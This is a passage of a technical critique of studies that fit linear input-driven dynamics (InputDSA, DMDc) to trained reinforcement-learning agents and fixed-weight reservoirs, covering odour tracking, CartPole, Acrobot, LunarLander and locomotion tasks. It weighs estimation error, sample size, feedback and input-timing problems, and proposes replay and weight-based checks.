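Huang and colleagues also computed the distances every 20 gradient updates during training. They report that the successful agents converged on a more consistent set of input-driven dynamics, while the unsuccessful agents diverged. They compare this to the "Anna Karenina principle", which in this context means that good solutions to a task resemble one another and poor ones vary.

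They also write that input similarity within each group decreased over training. Taken literally, this means that the successful agents ended up more alike than the unsuccessful ones but less alike than they were at the start, so "converged" would overstate what happened. Such a decrease is plausible because new networks draw their weights from the same random distribution, and a rotation may align them fairly well before training makes them different.

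Some of the variety among failures could also come from estimation error. Suppose every agent has the same B, with 50 rows and three columns, and each fitted entry has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The expected squared distance between two fits, before any rotation, is 0.03. If odour varies only a quarter as much in the failures' recordings, the errors in its column are four times as large, and the expected squared distance rises to 0.18. The failures would then look much more varied than the successes, even though all the agents respond identically.

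A split-half noise floor for each agent would show how much of the variety is real rather than noise. Huang and colleagues calculated such a floor for simulated systems but reported none for these agents. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* later tested the principle on fixed reservoirs.

### Ten agents and a missing difference

Five agents per group give ten distances within each group and 25 between groups. These 45 distances aren't independent, because each agent contributes to nine of them. If the ten distances within one group were all smaller than the ten within the other, a rank test that treated them as independent would give a p-value of about 0.00001. A test that reassigns whole agents to groups can't give a p-value below about 0.004, because there are only 252 ways to divide ten agents into two labelled groups of five. Huang and colleagues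 don't name the test they used to compare the agents.

Comparing the extremes can reveal a difference, but it exaggerates how closely B tracks success across all 15 agents. The best group also ranges widely, from 20% to 65%. Including the middle five would show whether agents with a more even B generally do better, or whether B only separates agents that learned something from those that learned nothing.

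Small groups are an even bigger problem for the intrinsic dynamics, where the result is no significant difference. Suppose someone measured one number in each agent, such as its longest timescale. With five agents per group, a standard t-test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the group averages are about two standard deviations apart. It would usually miss a smaller difference, even one that mattered for behaviour.

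Estimation error can also hide a difference in A more easily than one in B, because A has many more entries. With a rank of 50 and three inputs, an error of 0.01 per entry adds 0.5 to the expected squared difference in A but only 0.03 in B. To argue that the two groups have equal intrinsic dynamics, the analyst would have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the data rule out anything larger.

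### Does tracking depend on memory?

In the paper, Huang and colleagues conclude that success depends heavily on rapid responses to wind and odour. In their account for general readers, they go further and say that successful tracking relies on input-driven computation "rather than internal memory". This doesn't follow, even if successes and failures have identical A matrices. Comparing the two groups can only reveal how they differ, and both could share a memory that the task requires.

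The earlier study gives good reasons to think that the task requires memory. For example, recurrent agents outperformed feedforward ones, and Singh and colleagues could predict actions 10–18% more accurately when they added remembered quantities, such as the time since the last contact with odour, to the current observations. These results are from a different set of trained agents, but the task and network type are the same.

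The two studies are compatible if most agents develop adequate memory but only some learn to put the right information into it. The groups could then differ in whether odour reaches the slow mode, like the two networks with the same A in the earlier example. Computing each agent's fitted response to a pulse of odour, AᵏB, and measuring how long it lasts would help test this.

### Different agents smell different things

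All the comparisons so far assume that the recordings are equally informative about every agent. Huang and colleagues point out that small differences in policy change the observations an agent receives. They do not describe a common set of inputs for the comparison, so each fit presumably uses the agent's own episodes. A successful agent spends much of its time moving in and out of the plume, while one that loses the plume early may get an odour reading of zero for the rest of the episode.

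In the extreme case where an agent never smells anything during the recording, the pseudoinverse sets the odour column of B to zero, whatever the network's actual odour weights are. One singular value becomes zero, and the spectrum decays faster. The agent's failure would then have caused the faster decay that is supposed to explain the failure.

Milder differences can have the same effect because of how Subspace DMDc scales its estimated state. For example, two agents could have the same network, in which wind drives one unit and odour drives another, with equal weights and equal memory. If wind and odour vary independently and by the same amount, the two fitted singular values are equal. If the standard deviation of odour is only a quarter as large in the second agent's recording, the odour unit's activity is also a quarter as large, and its fitted input weight doubles relative to the wind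 unit's. The singular values are then in a ratio of 2 to 1, although the networks are identical. The check with plain DMDc covered the distances but not the singular values, so it doesn't rule this out.

Feedback may also affect the failures more. The network receives wind direction relative to the agent's head, so when the agent flies in steady spirals, this input rotates once per turn. If the hidden state goes round its closed loop at the same rate, a weighted sum of hidden units can reproduce the wind readings almost exactly. The fit then can't separate the wind's effect on the next state from that of the network's own rhythm, a problem that arises with any input that follows the state.

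Huang and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits in general terms. They say the method will miss some of the state's modes if the input varies too little, and that separating A from B can be difficult or impossible when the input is synchronised with the state or is a linear function of it. They also note that the method assumes additive inputs. For the rat recordings, they checked that the clicks varied enough to estimate B, but they report no such check for the odour agents.

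Some of these worries have good answers. The inputs are known exactly, the recording can include the whole hidden state, and randomness in the plume and in the agent's actions helps separate input from state. Huang and colleagues add that nonlinear feedback is acceptable as long as state and input aren't collinear, and that a comparison can be informative without near-perfect estimates. But the random puffs help mainly with agents that stay near the plume, so the estimates are likely to be worse for agents that fail.

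### Replaying the same inputs

A replay experiment could remove the difference in experience and break the feedback loop by feeding the observations from one recorded episode to all ten networks, each starting from the same hidden state. Repeating this with many episodes from each of the ten agents, then fitting A and B separately for each combination of network and source agent, would give 100 pairs of matrices.

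If the successful networks still had similar B matrices and the failed ones didn't, whichever agent supplied the observations, the difference would come from the networks themselves. If the fits instead grouped by the source of the observations, the original result would mostly reflect what each agent had smelled. The networks are small, so the experiment would take little computing time.

Episodes of steady spiralling are poor inputs for any network, because a network that receives a regular rhythm may settle into the same rhythm, making its state and input collinear again even without feedback. Adding small random changes to the replayed observations would help. Reporting the results separately for each source would show whether unfamiliar observations had changed a network's effective A and B.

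Replay would show whether unequal exposure to odour or the agents' control over their own inputs caused the difference in B. It would also make the comparison of A fairer, because no agent's matrix would depend on an unusually uninformative recording. The groups would be no larger, however, and finding no difference between them would still not show that they were equal. Fitting a linear model to a tanh network would still introduce error. The networks' activity could also still differ in size, so the scaling of the estimated state would remain a concern. Using DMDc without truncation or rescaling would avoid this scaling problem.

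An even simpler check is to compare the singular values of each network's input weights W, which are available without recordings and don't depend on what the agent smelled. If they also decay more slowly in the successful agents, the finding about B is probably real. If they don't, it could still be real, because saturation affects how strongly the weights act during an episode, but exposure would become a more likely explanation.

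### Cause and effect

Even a real difference in B might result from success rather than cause it. During training, the gradient for each odour weight is a sum over time steps, and each term includes the odour reading at that step as a factor, so steps without odour contribute nothing. An agent that finds the plume by luck early in training therefore gets much more opportunity to improve its odour weights than one that rarely finds it, and may become both more successful and more responsive to odour.

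The measurements taken every 20 updates could help show whether B becomes more even before an agent's success rate rises. That order would support the idea that the change in B helps the agent, but it wouldn't prove it, since an earlier change could cause both. Huang and colleagues' comparison over training doesn't establish the order, because they sorted the agents by final success.

Huang and colleagues did not test whether altering an agent's input weights changes its success. If a successful agent's weights were made less even, a drop in performance would be hard to interpret, because the rest of the network had adapted to the original weights. A better experiment would be to train many new agents with different levels of constraint on the singular values of W and compare how often agents at each level learn to reach the source.

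## Studies of agent behaviour and fixed reservoirs, 2026

The odour study fitted A and B to the agents' hidden activity, with their observations as the input. In March 2026, Redman instead treated the environment as the system and the agent's actions as its input, so his fits need only a record of those actions and of how the environment changed. In October 2026, Mai and Clarke's *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* examined hidden activity, as the odour study did, but in recurrent networks whose weights never change.

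We know in advance that the simulator's physics should determine the fitted matrices in the first study and that the network's weights should determine them in the second. If the matrices change when the physics or the weights don't, the cause must be in the recordings or the fit.

### Actions as the input

When the environment is the system, A should describe what happens if the agent does nothing, and B what each action does. Redman nevertheless expects A to depend on the agent, because different behaviours reveal different aspects of the physics. His example is LunarLander, a game where the agent must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. He expects a slow, controlled descent to give eigenvalues slightly below 1, and falling or hovering to give different ones.

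He summarises each fit by the largest eigenvalue magnitude of A, which he uses as a measure of stability, and the rank of the controllability matrix, scaled so that full rank equals 1. A higher rank means actions can push the state in more directions. The rank is a crude measure because it counts a direction in full even if actions hardly affect it. For example, with A = diag(0.9, 0.5), the matrix has rank 2 whether B is (1, 1) or (1, 0.001).

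Redman trained agents on three standard tasks with two algorithms, PPO and A2C. Both train an actor using a critic, but PPO also limits how much a single update can change the policy.

| Task | Goal | State variables | Actions | Training epochs | Longest episode (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 4 | 2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Acrobot | Swing a two-link arm above a line | 6 | 3 | 10,000 | 500 |
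| LunarLander | Land between two flags | 8 | 4 | 50,000 | 1,000 |

He trained 25 agents with each algorithm and saved them at five points in training. At each point he recorded 100 new episodes per agent and fitted plain DMDc, stacking four or five successive states.

In CartPole, the PPO agents outperformed the A2C agents after the first 200 epochs, and their largest eigenvalues were closer to 1. The controllability rank rose in both groups and was similar between them. In LunarLander, the PPO agents also performed better, with smaller eigenvalues and higher ranks. The A2C agents improved on both measures early in training and then stopped improving.

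On Acrobot, the A2C agents learned faster at first, and their largest eigenvalue fell sharply within 2,000 epochs. The PPO agents eventually overtook them and showed a larger fall in the eigenvalue and a larger rise in rank. After about 6,000 epochs, the two groups earned similar rewards but had very different ranks, so the measures can distinguish agents that reward alone can't.

Redman interprets a smaller eigenvalue as greater stability in CartPole and LunarLander, but as less stable, more transient motion in Acrobot, where the arm has to be flung upwards. Both interpretations suit their tasks. However, in a linear model a smaller eigenvalue always means faster decay, so anyone who monitors a new task this way has to decide beforehand whether a smaller or larger eigenvalue counts as progress.

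### Why A changes when the physics doesn't

In CartPole, A can vary only slightly because the system stays close to linear in every state the agent reaches. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, and within that range the sine of the angle differs from the angle by less than 1%.

*Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) uses the linearised CartPole as an example of a system with a strictly unstable mode. With the simulator's default settings, this mode has an eigenvalue of about 1.08, so a small lean doubles roughly every nine steps if uncorrected. A correct estimate of A should contain this eigenvalue for every agent, skilled or not, and the eigenvalue should be easy to find because the effects of actions on an unstable mode grow over time. Yet the largest eigenvalue in Redman's analysis differs between PPO and A2C agents and changes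 during training.

LunarLander poses a similar puzzle. In free flight, gravity and the engines change the craft's velocities, and the velocities change its position and angle. The state matrix of such a system has eigenvalues of exactly 1, whether the craft is falling, hovering or landing. A steep fall doesn't require an eigenvalue above 1, because with one-hot coding each action's column of B can include the pull of gravity. The three behaviours would have different eigenvalues if the fit ignored the actions, but they shouldn't if it separates the actions correctly.

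Different agents visit different parts of the state space, and this probably matters more in the other parts of these tasks. In Acrobot, the state contains the sine and cosine of each angle. The sine changes at a rate equal to the cosine times the angular velocity, a product that a linear model lacks. The cosine stays close to 1 for small swings but falls to 0.5 at 60 degrees, so fits to small and large swings can give different matrices. In LunarLander, an agent that lands adds steps to the data in which the craft touches the ground or stands still. The direction of the main engine's thrust also depends on the craft's angle, which DMDc can't represent because it has no products of states and actions.

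Feedback is a more likely explanation for CartPole. Suppose the pole's tilt would naturally grow by 8% per step, but a skilled agent's pushes make it shrink by 5%. A fit that ignored the actions would give an eigenvalue of 0.95, while one that perfectly separated their effect from the pole's own dynamics would give 1.08. If the actions follow the state closely and the fit only partly separates the two effects, the eigenvalue will lie between these values, perhaps close to 1. It would then improve with the agent's skill, but only because A included some of the effect of the agent's control.

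In principle, CartPole recordings allow a perfect separation of intrinsic from input-driven dynamics, because the simulator adds no noise and the agents choose between two pushes of fixed strength, partly at random. But truncation can prevent this. Redman set the rank to 0.95, which in the PyDMD package means keeping enough directions to cover 95% of the total squared size of the data. If the cart's position typically varies by 0.5 and the pole's angle by 0.05 radians, the angle contributes only a hundredth as much as the position, and the fit could easily discard the direction that contains the unstable mode. With an unskilled agent, the pole falls in every episode, so its motion makes up more of the data and is more likely to survive truncation. This alone could make skilled agents appear more stable.

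Redman required a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01, but this check may not detect the problem. If the pole's angle typically varies by 0.05 radians, a model that always predicted an upright pole would have an error of only 0.0025.

To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter could replace half of each trained agent's actions with random ones and fit the data without truncation. If the eigenvalue were then near 1.08 for every agent, the original differences would have come from feedback and truncation. Repeating the original analysis with plain DMD, which ignores the actions, would show whether including them had made any difference.

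### Progress before the reward rises

Redman's most interesting result doesn't depend on separating intrinsic from input-driven dynamics correctly. The A2C agents' reward hardly changed during the first 1,000 epochs of CartPole, but towards the end of that period their largest eigenvalue was falling and their controllability rank was rising. Redman suspected that the agents were improving in a way the reward didn't show, so he trained A2C agents for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and had improved greatly by epoch 1,600.

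He suggests that the two numbers may be hidden progress measures, a term from research on how neural networks learn. It refers to quantities that change steadily while a network's overall score stays flat. Such a measure could help someone decide whether to continue a training run that seems to have stalled. A biased estimate of A could still serve this purpose, since a progress measure only has to predict later improvement.

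Extending the training was a fair test, but it is only one case, and many agents would improve with more training anyway. A stronger test would compare the 25 agents. If the measures are informative, the agents whose eigenvalues fall first should also be the first to earn more reward. It is just as important to check the agents that never improve, because a measure that changed in them too would give false alarms.

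The progress may also have been less hidden than it seems, because Redman plots the median reward. In CartPole, the reward is the number of steps before the episode ends. If all 100 episodes last 10 steps at first, and 40 of them later last 100 steps, the median stays at 10 while the mean rises to 46. The mean reward, the length of the best episodes or the average lean of the pole might have given the same warning without a model. DMDc would have to beat these simpler measures to be worth using for this purpose.

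Redman acknowledges that he examined only a few points in training and that his environments are simple, with discrete actions, deterministic physics and fully observed states. He suggests combining his approach with fits to the networks' hidden activity.

### Reservoirs with fixed weights

An echo state network is a recurrent network whose input and recurrent weights keep their initial values. This fixed network is known as a reservoir, and training changes only the part that reads its state. In the notation used for the odour agents, a reservoir follows

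x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + α tanh( R x(t) + W u(t) )

The leak rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the units change. The designer scales R so that its largest eigenvalue magnitude is below 1. This is meant to give the reservoir the echo state property, which means the effect of its starting state fades until the state depends only on past inputs.

In *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Léger, Hamon and colleagues (2023) placed a reservoir between an agent's observations and its policy. The reservoir receives the current observation, the previous action and the previous reward. The policy, trained with PPO, receives only the reservoir's state. Their method also uses simulated evolution to tune the reservoir's general settings. Mai and Clarke adapted the tasks and code but left out the evolution, so their training changes only the policy.

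Mai and Clarke wanted to know whether brain-like wiring affects what a reservoir does. They generated reservoirs with a weighted stochastic block model (WSBM), which divides the units into groups. The groups to which two units belong determine the probability of a connection between them and the distribution of its weight. The study compares five classes:

- Assortative reservoirs have higher average weights within groups than between them.
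- Disassortative reservoirs have higher average weights between groups.
- Core–periphery reservoirs have an average weight between groups that lies between the averages within each group.
- Mixed reservoirs combine these patterns.
- Erdős–Rényi reservoirs have random connections without group structure and serve as the comparison.

From each class, the researchers chose 20 reservoirs that differed as much as possible in eight structural measures, such as how modular the network is and what fraction of its weights are negative. They chose them before looking at performance or dynamics, which avoided selecting reservoirs for the result they hoped to find. They then tested all 100 reservoirs on controlling simulated bodies from partial observations.

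### Structure and reward

The agents' total reward per episode varied widely, from 221 to 3,010 in Hopper (a one-legged robot), from 124 to 1,891 in Walker2d (a two-legged robot), and from 17.8 to 128.7 in Swimmer (a chain of segments in a fluid). But reservoir structure didn't predict these differences. Among all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, the absolute rank correlation between structural distance and difference in reward was at most 0.012 in each task. Within the five classes, two of 15 tests reached nominal significance, in inconsistent directions. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least two such results about 17% of the time.

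Mai and Clarke conclude that connectivity matters, but that their eight measures don't capture the relevant aspect of it. The first claim doesn't follow, because they trained only one policy per reservoir, and chance during training can also produce a wide range of results. The 15 odour agents had the same design, but their success rates ranged from zero to 65%. Mai and Clarke acknowledge that their data can't separate the two causes, and they name repeated training runs as the main extension of their work.

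Training noise also weakens the evidence that structure doesn't matter. If chance accounts for most of the variation in reward, even a real effect of structure would produce only a small correlation. The 4,950 pairs also contain less information than 4,950 independent pairs would, because each reservoir appears in 99 of them. Training five policies on each of 20 reservoirs would have taken the same number of runs and shown how much of the variation comes from the reservoirs.

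### Two findings that successful agents are alike

Mai and Clarke also used InputDSA to compare the ten most successful reservoirs with the ten least successful. They report that the successful ones had similar dynamics while the others varied, and conclude that this confirms the Anna Karenina principle. Their conclusion is broader than that of Huang and colleagues, who found such a pattern only in the response to input.

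| | Odour-tracking agents | Reservoir agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent weights | Trained | Fixed |
| Agents compared | Best 5 and worst 5 of 15 | Best 10 and worst 10 of 100 |
| Main method of fitting | Subspace DMDc | Plain DMDc |
| Inputs | Wind and odour | Observation, last action, last reward |
| Intrinsic dynamics | No significant difference between groups | Successful agents more alike |
| Input-driven dynamics | Successful agents more alike | Successful agents more alike |

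The evidence for the broader claim is mostly visual. Mai and Clarke show matrices of pairwise distances for Swimmer and describe the patterns in them, but they report no significance test for the difference between the groups. Their data would support a permutation test that reassigns whole reservoirs. There are 184,756 ways to divide 20 reservoirs into two labelled groups of ten, so the test could give a very small p-value if the difference is real.

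Training can't have made the reservoirs alike, because it changed neither R nor the input weights W. This is a more basic problem for Mai and Clarke's claim that the demands of the task force successful networks to converge. The input weights were also random, and two random input matrices of the same kind have nearly equal singular values if the reservoir has many more units than inputs, so a rotation can align them well. Contrary to what Mai and Clarke's interpretation suggests, the scattered input distances among the failures are therefore unlikely to reflect input weights that had become "uncoordinated".

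Two explanations could account for the pattern without any change in weights. One is selection, in which some reservoirs happen to start with suitable dynamics and therefore do well. The other is that successful agents move in similar ways, so their reservoirs receive similar inputs. Inputs affect the fitted matrices even when the weights are fixed, because they determine how close each tanh unit is to saturation and how well the fit can separate A from B.

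The results from two other tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, are compatible with the second explanation. In both, rewards varied much less and all the reservoirs had similar dynamics. Agents that behave alike would produce this result even if their reservoirs had little in common. Mai and Clarke also found no significant relationship between structural distance and state distance. This is surprising if the fits mainly measure the reservoirs' own dynamics, since the connections determine those dynamics, but the eight structural measures may miss the relevant properties.

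Fitting the same reservoirs before training would distinguish between the explanations. If the ones that later succeed are already more alike at that point, selection is the better explanation. If the pattern appears only after training, it must come from the inputs and the activity they produce, because training does not change the reservoirs. Feeding the same recorded inputs to all the reservoirs would provide a second test.

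The second outcome would also weaken the odour result, because it would show that differences in experience alone can produce an Anna Karenina pattern. Such differences are one of the main alternative explanations for why the successful odour agents have similar B matrices.

### Which input drives the next state?

The reservoir's inputs include the agent's previous action, so they depend partly on the reservoir's state, as in the fingertip task. Random exploration would help separate the action's effect from the state's, but Mai and Clarke measured reward in deterministic episodes. If they fitted the matrices to the same episodes, only nonlinearity in the policy could separate the two effects.

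Another problem is that Mai and Clarke describe the timing of the inputs inconsistently. They fit x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), but define x(t) as the state after the reservoir has processed u(t). Under that definition, the input that produces x(t+1) is u(t+1), which the model leaves out. In their update equation for the reservoir, u(t) produces x(t+1), so the code may be correct and only the description wrong.

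If the code follows the description, the damage depends on the kind of input. Take a single unit that keeps half its activity at each step:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t+1)

The correct values are a = 0.5 and b = 1, and a fit that uses u(t+1) recovers them in all three cases below. A fit that uses u(t) instead gives these values in a long recording:

| Input | Estimate of a | Estimate of b |
|---|---|---|
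| Independent from step to step | 0.50 | 0 |
| Correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring steps | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Sine wave that repeats every 12 steps | −0.27 | 2.00 |

In the first two cases, the estimate of a is still correct, but the estimate of b depends on how well the current input predicts the next one. With the sine wave, both estimates are wrong because the fit uses the state and the old input together to reconstruct the missing input. *BRAID* warns of the same problem in models of brain activity, where the dynamics of an omitted input can look intrinsic.

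The sine wave may be the most relevant case, since efficient swimming is rhythmic. If the successful Swimmer agents moved with similar rhythms, a misaligned fit could give them similar A and B matrices even if their reservoirs differed. Refitting with the inputs shifted by one step would quickly show whether this happened.

### When N4SID and InputDSA failed

Mai and Clarke used plain DMDc because N4SID, the algorithm behind Subspace DMDc, was unstable on their reservoirs, with some joint distances exceeding 10⁶. They suggest that the reservoirs operate near the edge of chaos, which made some matrices in the calculation nearly singular.

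A small error in the fitted A could also produce such numbers, because the joint distance depends on high powers of A. If a reservoir has 100 units and N4SID returns an eigenvalue of 1.07, its hundredth power is about 870, and the square of that is about 750,000. Huang and colleagues' algorithm guards against this, but an implementation without a safeguard could easily produce distances of 10⁶. The separate state distance doesn't use these powers, so if it remained moderate, the problem would lie more in the comparison than in the fit.

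The previous action may also have contributed, if it was nearly a linear function of the state. The version of the algorithm may matter too, since Huang and colleagues tried two and found one less stable. Plain DMDc is a reasonable choice for a reservoir in any case, because the analyst can record every unit.

Mai and Clarke also report that InputDSA failed with a simple input. They used it to compare reservoirs, one from each class, driven by the Mackey–Glass series, a chaotic signal with one value per step. They attribute the failure to the input's low dimensionality and contrast this case with Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, a random signal that drifts back towards its average.

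Predictability is probably the deeper problem. Forecasting the Mackey–Glass series is a standard test for reservoirs, and they do it well using only a weighted sum of their units. The next input is therefore almost a linear function of the current state, so DMDc can't separate their effects. The better a reservoir forecasts the series, the less we can learn about A and B from its recordings. The noise input is easier to handle because part of each step can't be predicted from the state.

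The same reasoning suggests that the successful locomotion agents could be the hardest to analyse, because a skilled swimmer with a regular stroke may receive more predictable inputs than one that thrashes about. In the odour task, the agents that failed probably gave the less informative recordings, since they rarely smelled anything. The fit could therefore be worse for successful agents in the locomotion study and for failed agents in the odour study.

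### Checking the fitted A against known weights

The reservoir's weights offer a direct way to detect these errors, because a good A should resemble the average of the network's state Jacobians. With the leak rate included, the Jacobian at each step is

J(t) = (1 − α)I + αD(t)R

where I is the identity matrix and D(t) again holds each unit's sensitivity on its diagonal. Because of the leak, this sensitivity depends on the unit's tanh value and not directly on its state. Rearranging the update equation gives the tanh value as [x(t+1) − (1 − α)x(t)]/α, and the entry in D(t) is 1 minus its square. The average of αD(t)W provides the same check for B.

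Mai and Clarke's reservoirs allow an even simpler test. They draw each connection once and use it in both directions, so R is symmetric. As a result, J(t) and its average have only real eigenvalues, even when some units are close to saturation. If the largest eigenvalue magnitude of R is r, the eigenvalues all lie between

1 − α − αr and 1 − α + αr

For α = 0.5 and r = 0.9, this range is 0.05 to 0.95. A fitted eigenvalue above 1 or a complex pair with a clear rotation would therefore be a warning sign. The rotation would probably come from the rhythm of the agent's movements, since the reservoir can't produce one by itself under these conditions. The test works best without truncation, which can change the eigenvalues.

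One can also predict the distances between reservoirs from the weights. When activity is low, every entry of D(t) is close to 1 and A should be close to (1 − α)I + αR. For two such symmetric matrices, the separate state distance is the sum of the squared differences between their eigenvalues, paired in order of size. Suppose two reservoirs have two units each and α = 0.5, and R has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.6 in the first and 0.9 and 0.1 in the second. A should then have eigenvalues 0.95 and 0.80 in the first and 0.95 and 0.55 in the second, which gives a distance of (0.80 − 0.55)² = 0.0625.

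Mai and Clarke could calculate these distances for all 100 reservoirs without recording any episodes. If the successful reservoirs are also more alike by this measure, selection would explain at least part of the similarity in their intrinsic dynamics. If they aren't, the similarity in the fitted A matrices more likely comes from the agents' inputs, from saturation or from the fit.
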